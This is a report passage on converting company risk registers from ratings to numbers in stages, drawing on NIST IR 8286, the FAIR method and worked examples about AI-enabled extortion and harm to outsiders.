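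Narrow ranges need a separate check, because an analyst may sincerely believe a range that is too narrow. If the analyst's earlier ranges proved too narrow, the regulator could widen the new one accordingly before calculating the mean. A developer would then gain nothing by hiring the most confident analyst.

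## How can a company move its risk register from ratings to numbers in stages?

A company doesn't have to convert its whole risk register at once. It can put numbers on a few large risks and leave the rest as ratings for years. The most detailed public guidance comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose IR 8286 series explains how to keep a register of cybersecurity risks and combine it with a company's other risks. NIST has revised three reports in the series, all dated December 2025. One of them, NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025), suggests that a company might begin with qualitative ratings and use more numbers as its information and history grow. (ERM stands for enterprise risk management, the management of all of a company's risks together.)

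NIST doesn't set out a fixed sequence. Here is one that seems workable:

| Stage | Inputs | Output | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite entries as scenarios | Old register, incident reports, interviews with risk owners | One clearly described event per entry | Two readers agree on which past incidents would have counted |
| 2. Attach ranges to the scale | Scenarios, the raters' reasons | Bands for yearly probability and for loss in dollars | Two raters working alone mostly choose the same or neighbouring bands |
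| 3. Estimate the few largest risks | Incident data, test results, trained estimators | A range for each factor, with its source | A second estimator's ranges overlap with the first's |
| 4. Simulate losses | The ranges, and a limit that the board set beforehand | The chance of exceeding the limit | The result supports a decision that reasonable changes to the inputs don't reverse |
| 5. Record and score forecasts | Dated forecasts and their outcomes | An accuracy record for each estimator | Ranges contain the outcome about as often as they should, so the company can quantify more entries |

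Stages 1, 3, 4 and 5 come from NIST's guidance. NIST also describes numerical bands, but making them a separate stage is this report's synthesis of the research on ratings discussed earlier. The tests for moving from one stage to the next don't come from any standard.

The sequence is compatible with ISO 31000, the main international standard on risk management, which allows both ratings and numbers. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step process based partly on ISO 31000: set the context, then identify, analyse, prioritise, respond to and monitor the risks. A company that already works this way can keep its process and change only how it describes and estimates risks.

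### Rewriting the entries

Some entries are too vague for anyone to estimate. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a manager who is "worried about floods". They rewrite this as a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, damages critical file servers and costs the company revenue. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) builds each scenario from an asset, a threat, a weakness that exposes the asset to the threat, and a consequence. The extortion entry from earlier might become (all details are invented, as are the figures for this company below):

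> Criminals use an AI model to break into the company's network through an unpatched remote-access server. They encrypt its order and production files. The backups are on the same network, so the factory stops for ten days.

An estimator now knows what to look up, such as how often criminals attack servers of this kind and what a day without production costs. The entry also suggests an obvious precaution, keeping a backup somewhere else. NIST advises companies to make such easy fixes immediately, before the register is complete.

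The consequence should include losses that come later. A thief who copies customer records may not interrupt the business, but the company could still face fines, lawsuits and lost customers once people find out. Quinn and colleagues warn that leaving out these secondary losses makes the total too low and can lead a company to choose the wrong response.

Rewriting the entries usually shortens the register. "Unpatched server" is a weakness and "ransomware gangs" is a threat, so neither is a risk by itself. NIST suggests removing such entries after talking to whoever owns the register. The company can keep the assumptions and sources for each risk in a separate record, so that the register stays short enough to read.

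The company could test the new entry by giving two managers descriptions of ten past incidents and asking which ones the entry covers. If they disagree about whether it covers a two-day stoppage, they would mean different things by a 5% probability.

### Attaching numbers to the scale

The numbers in a risk register need units. The sample register by Quinn and colleagues lists a ransomware attack with likelihood and impact both scored 0.9, and multiplies them to get an "exposure" of 80%, rated high. The proposed response costs $3.7 million. A reader can't tell whether it is worth the money, because the register doesn't define an impact of 1. If it means a loss of $10 million, and the likelihood is per year, the expected loss is $8.1 million a year, and the response could pay for itself within months. If it means $1 million, the expected loss is $810,000 a year, and the response would take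 more than four years to pay for itself even if it eliminated the risk.

The extortion company avoids this problem by defining "unlikely" as 1–10% a year and "severe" as $10 million to $100 million. It should do the same in every division before it merges their registers. NIST's advice on merging includes converting one scale to another, such as "high, medium, low" to "1, 2, 3". This makes the columns match, but a "high" loss might be $100,000 in one division and $10 million in another.

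Once the entries have bands, the company can choose a few for closer study. NIST likewise advises companies that are new to this to start with a limited number of top risks. The company should sort the entries by the top of their expected-loss range, so that it doesn't discard a risk that might be very large just because its midpoint is small.

### Estimating the largest risks with FAIR

One of NIST's examples shows how easily an estimate can go wrong at this stage. Security managers think there is a 50–70% chance that criminals will attack a company's payroll system, and that a successful attack would most likely cost $2 million. NIST multiplies the midpoint, 60%, by $2 million to get an exposure of $1.2 million. But 60% is the chance of an attack, and the $2 million loss occurs only if the attack succeeds. If only 30% of attacks succeed, the exposure is $360,000.

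The FAIR method mentioned earlier, whose name stands for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is designed to keep these quantities apart. It divides a risk into how often losses occur and how large they are, then divides each of these further. Here is how it would apply to the extortion:

| FAIR factor | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often criminals come across the company's systems | 40 times a year |
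| Probability of action | The chance that they then attack | 5% |
| Threat event frequency | Attacks per year (40 × 5%) | 2 |
| Threat capability | An attacker's skill and resources relative to other attackers | Varies by attacker |
| Resistance strength | How capable an attacker the defences can stop | Stops the weakest 97% |
| Vulnerability, or susceptibility | The chance that an attack succeeds | 3% |
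| Loss event frequency | Successful attacks per year (2 × 3%) | 0.06 |
| Primary loss | Direct costs, such as lost production and repairs | $12 million |
| Secondary loss | Costs from other people's reactions, such as fines and lawsuits (a 50% chance of $16 million) | $8 million |
| Loss magnitude | Primary plus secondary loss | $20 million |

The expected loss is 0.06 × $20 million, or $1.2 million a year. In practice, each value would be a range. Estimators can skip the lower factors when they have better evidence for a higher one. For example, if the company's logs show about two serious attacks a year, estimators don't need to guess the contact frequency.

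In FAIR, "vulnerability" is a probability, whereas NIST uses the word in its usual security sense of a weakness, such as an unpatched server. Many practitioners now say "susceptibility" to avoid confusion.

AI can affect several of these factors. If it doubles both threat event frequency and susceptibility (because the same defences now stop only 94% of attackers), the expected loss rises to $4.8 million a year.

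FAIR handles this kind of change poorly. Jackson and colleagues argue that existing cyber risk frameworks were made for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and don't account for AI systems that attack on their own, rapid gains in capability, or how a particular AI ability makes a particular attack possible. A company can partly address this by re-estimating the attack rate and susceptibility whenever a much more capable model comes out. It would still need a risk model of the attack to work out how much to change these estimates.

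The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, has published guidance on generative AI. *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* lists five sources of risk: staff who use AI tools without approval, models the company builds, applications it hosts on a model, models a supplier manages for it, and attackers who use AI. Users write scenarios for each source and quantify them with FAIR. *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* works through two cases. In the first, a leak of confidential data, it estimates susceptibility from the strength of the company's controls. The second, harm from undesirable content, is harder because the analyst has to decide what counts as a loss event. *Navigating the New Frontier* covers AI from outside suppliers, including the danger that someone manipulates an AI agent through the text it reads. This guidance is mostly about what AI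 could cost the company that uses it, and much less about catastrophes.

### Getting honest ranges

NIST's simplest method for filling in the factors is to ask an expert for a best case, a most likely value and a worst case. In its example, a phishing attack would cost $35,000 at best, most likely $50,000, and $80,000 at worst. The PERT formula described earlier gives an average of $52,500.

NIST then estimates the standard deviation as one-sixth of the distance between the worst and best cases, which is $7,500. If the errors follow a bell curve, the loss has a 95% chance of falling between about $37,500 and $67,500. But NIST prints a 95% range of $25,500 to $79,500, which would require a standard deviation of $13,500. A company that builds this formula into a spreadsheet will get much narrower ranges than those in the example. The formula also works only if losses almost never exceed the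 expert's worst case, which is optimistic for most experts.

Training can help people make better estimates. NIST recommends an "equivalent bet" test, in which estimators ask themselves whether they would bet money on their range. In the usual version, someone who has given a 90% range imagines choosing between winning $100 if the true value falls inside it and winning $100 on a wheel spin with a 90% chance of success. Anyone who would choose the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it. NIST also suggests small workshops where people challenge each other's assumptions. Participants should make their own estimates first, as in the IDEA protocol.

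Both likelihood and loss need a range. For the payroll system, NIST suggests a company could record an exposure of $1.02 million to $1.44 million, but this varies only the loss, with the likelihood fixed at 60%. Using the full likelihood range of 50–70% as well gives $850,000 to $1.68 million, which is about twice as wide.

Some companies may find that the data are too poor for any of this. IEC 31010, the international standard on techniques for assessing risk, warns in a passage that NIST quotes that quantitative techniques generally need high-quality data. It adds that the rigour of applying one can improve understanding even when the result is uncertain. In the extortion example, the company might discover that nobody knows how long restoring the files would take. It can find out by running a test restore, even if it doesn't trust the final estimate.

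### Comparing the losses with a limit

The ranges go into a simulation, which gives the probability of losing more than any given amount in a year. Quinn and colleagues show a loss exceedance curve for an imaginary organisation with a 38% chance of losing at least $5 million a year, and describe this as a strong incentive to improve its security. That would be true for a small firm, but a large bank might regard the same result as good news. A company therefore has to decide how much loss is acceptable before it can use the curve to judge whether to act.

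NIST distinguishes risk appetite from risk tolerance. Risk appetite is a broad statement from senior leaders, for example that email should be available for most of the day. Risk tolerance is narrower and measurable, for example that email must not be down for more than five minutes during core hours. The extortion company's board might say that it wants to avoid losses that would force it to borrow, then set a tolerance of at most a 1% chance per year of losing more than $50 million.

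The limit should apply to the whole register. If extortion has a 0.6% chance of costing more than $50 million in a year and a factory fire has a 0.7% chance, each entry is within the limit, but the two together exceed it.

Boards should choose the limit before they see the results. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by SaferAI, makes a similar case for AI developers. In its example, two people argue about whether a set of safeguards is good enough. One eventually puts the chance of a disaster that would kill more than a million people at 5% and calls that acceptable. Their disagreement was partly about values, so further testing of the model would not have resolved it.

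Some boards prefer a single figure to a curve. One such figure is value at risk, a measure from finance that NIST mentions. At the 99% level, it is the loss that the company will exceed in only 1% of years so, like any percentile, it can miss a rarer catastrophe.

### Keeping score

NIST notes that comparing forecasts with outcomes is common in finance but rare in cybersecurity. It recommends tracking which experts turn out to be accurate and relying more on them in later rounds. To do this, a company has to write down each forecast with a date, a deadline and a clear rule for deciding the outcome.

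The largest risks happen too rarely for a company to score its forecasts of them, so most forecasts should be about smaller events that affect those risks. The company in the extortion example could forecast how many staff will click on a test phishing email, how many serious attacks will reach its servers in the next quarter, and how many hours a trial restoration from backup will take. If it made ten forecasts a quarter, it would have 40 results within a year, enough to show whether its ranges are much too narrow.

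A year without a breach of the limit is much weaker evidence. NIST gives the example of a retailer that doesn't want any website outage to last longer than four hours. Its site went down four times in a year, for 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 hours, so it stayed within its limit. But with only four outages, the retailer can't be 95% confident that fewer than half of all outages would last more than four hours. Each outage was also longer than the one before, and that trend should concern the retailer enough to outweigh its clean record.

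After a year, the company should also check whether the numbers changed any decisions. If the ratings would have led to the same spending, quantifying more entries may waste effort. NIST accepts that an inexpensive qualitative analysis is the right choice for some organisations.

### Who uses these methods, and do they help?

The evidence on adoption is poor. According to Quinn and colleagues, companies often quantify cyber risk in dollars on an ad hoc basis, sometimes with less rigour than they apply to other risks. NIST writes that many people in cybersecurity have only recently recognised the value of a more quantitative approach. Neither source gives a number for how many companies have tried such an approach.

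The FAIR Institute's material on AI suggests that some companies have tried to move from ratings to numbers. Its webinar page on AI risk management lists a conference session called "Launching a FAIR Risk Management Program for AI at Dropbox". The title indicates that Dropbox started a programme, but it isn't evidence that the programme worked.

Much of this material also comes from people with something to sell. An employee of Safe Security, which sells risk quantification software and is the FAIR Institute's technical adviser, wrote the *Playbook*. The company also helped produce the research in the guide to getting started. NIST is more independent, but it has some connection to the institute. Quinn and colleagues say that quantitative methods "are preferred", though not always possible, and they thank more than 20 people from the FAIR Institute for contributions and feedback. Several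 of these people work at large companies such as Mastercard, Novartis and SAP, which shows that some practitioners are interested in FAIR but doesn't establish that their employers use it.

The case for quantified registers currently rests mainly on logic, rather than on evidence that they improve decisions. A company can't weigh a $3.7 million precaution against an 80% "exposure". But NIST explains its methods with imaginary organisations and doesn't compare companies that switched to numbers with similar ones that kept their ratings. Critics of risk matrices complain that no published study shows matrices improve decisions, and the same standard should apply to quantified registers. The logical case is a good reason to try numbers on a few risks, but a weak reason to buy expensive software to quantify 200 risks.

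### Adding up the entries

A board will want a total, but simply summing the entries can mislead it in two ways. Suppose a register has two entries, each with a 5% annual chance of a $20 million loss. The total depends on how they are related:

| Relationship between the entries | Chance of losing $20 million | Chance of losing $40 million | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 9.5% | 0.25% | $2 million |
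| Separate losses that always happen together | 0% | 5% | $2 million |
| The same loss, entered twice | 5% | 0% | $1 million |

If one department lists "ransomware" and another lists "production stoppage", both may be describing the same attack. Adding their expected losses then counts the attack twice. If a single attack would instead cause two separate losses, the total expected loss of $2 million is correct, but a simulation that treats the losses as independent will underestimate the chance of a $40 million year by a factor of 20. Shared causes are likely with AI, because one new model could help criminals with extortion, fraud and data theft.

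NIST tells companies to combine duplicate and similar risks when they merge registers. Quinn and colleagues add that if a website and a customer help desk could each fail, the register may need a third entry for both failing at once. The company then has to subtract the chance of both failing from each of the original entries. If each service has a 5% chance of failing and there is a 2% chance that both fail, the entries should be 3% for the website alone, 3% for the help desk alone and 2% for both.

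Combining entries can understate the company's overall risk. NIST suggests that a manager could merge several units' estimates by taking the lowest as the best case, the highest as the worst case and the average of the others as the most likely value. Suppose three divisions estimate their annual chance of a data theft at 2%, 5% and 10%. NIST's method gives a combined likelihood of about 5%, which is reasonable for a typical division. But the board needs the chance that at least one division suffers a theft, which is 16% if the thefts are independent.

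### Losses the company never pays

A company can't lose more than it has. If an AI developer with assets of $500 million causes $50 billion of damage, it will go bankrupt and other people will bear the remaining $49.5 billion. FAIR includes some harm to outsiders as secondary loss, but only to the extent that they make the company pay for it. A register that records only the company's losses will therefore give almost the same priority to a disaster that only bankrupts the company as to one that also devastates a country.

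Here are two invented entries from such a developer's register. One is a data centre failure that interrupts its service, with a 10% chance per year. The other is a cyberattack in which criminals use its model to cause the $50 billion of damage, with a 0.1% chance per year. All $500 million of the developer's assets go to the victims as compensation, so the last column counts that money only once.

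| Entry | Loss to the company | Loss to others | Expected annual loss to the company | Expected annual loss to others | Expected annual loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre failure | $20 million | $5 million | $2 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Cyberattack using the model | $500 million | $49.5 billion | $0.5 million | $49.5 million | $50 million |

The data centre is four times the larger risk if the register counts only the company's own losses, but the cyberattack is 20 times the larger once it includes harm to others. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of the cyberattack would reduce the company's expected losses by only $250,000 a year, so it would look like a bad investment, even though it would reduce everyone else's by nearly $25 million. The company's expected loss from the attack would still be $0.5 million if the attack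 did $500 billion of damage instead of $50 billion.

Adding a column for harm outside the company would be a small change to NIST's format. Quinn and colleagues' sample enterprise-wide register already has separate columns for financial, reputational and mission impact. Their definition of cybersecurity risk also covers harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation, but none of the three columns records that harm directly. Speakers in the FAIR Institute's webinar also noted that the risk from an AI model can fall on the company that builds it, the company that hosts it, its users or society at large.

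The figures in the new column will usually be rough, but they may still be good enough to rank the risks. In this example, the cyberattack is the larger risk to everyone as long as its annual chance is above one in 20,000. Deaths should have their own column so that the company doesn't have to put a price on a life. The board's $50 million limit is based on what the company can afford to lose, so the company needs a separate limit for harm to others.
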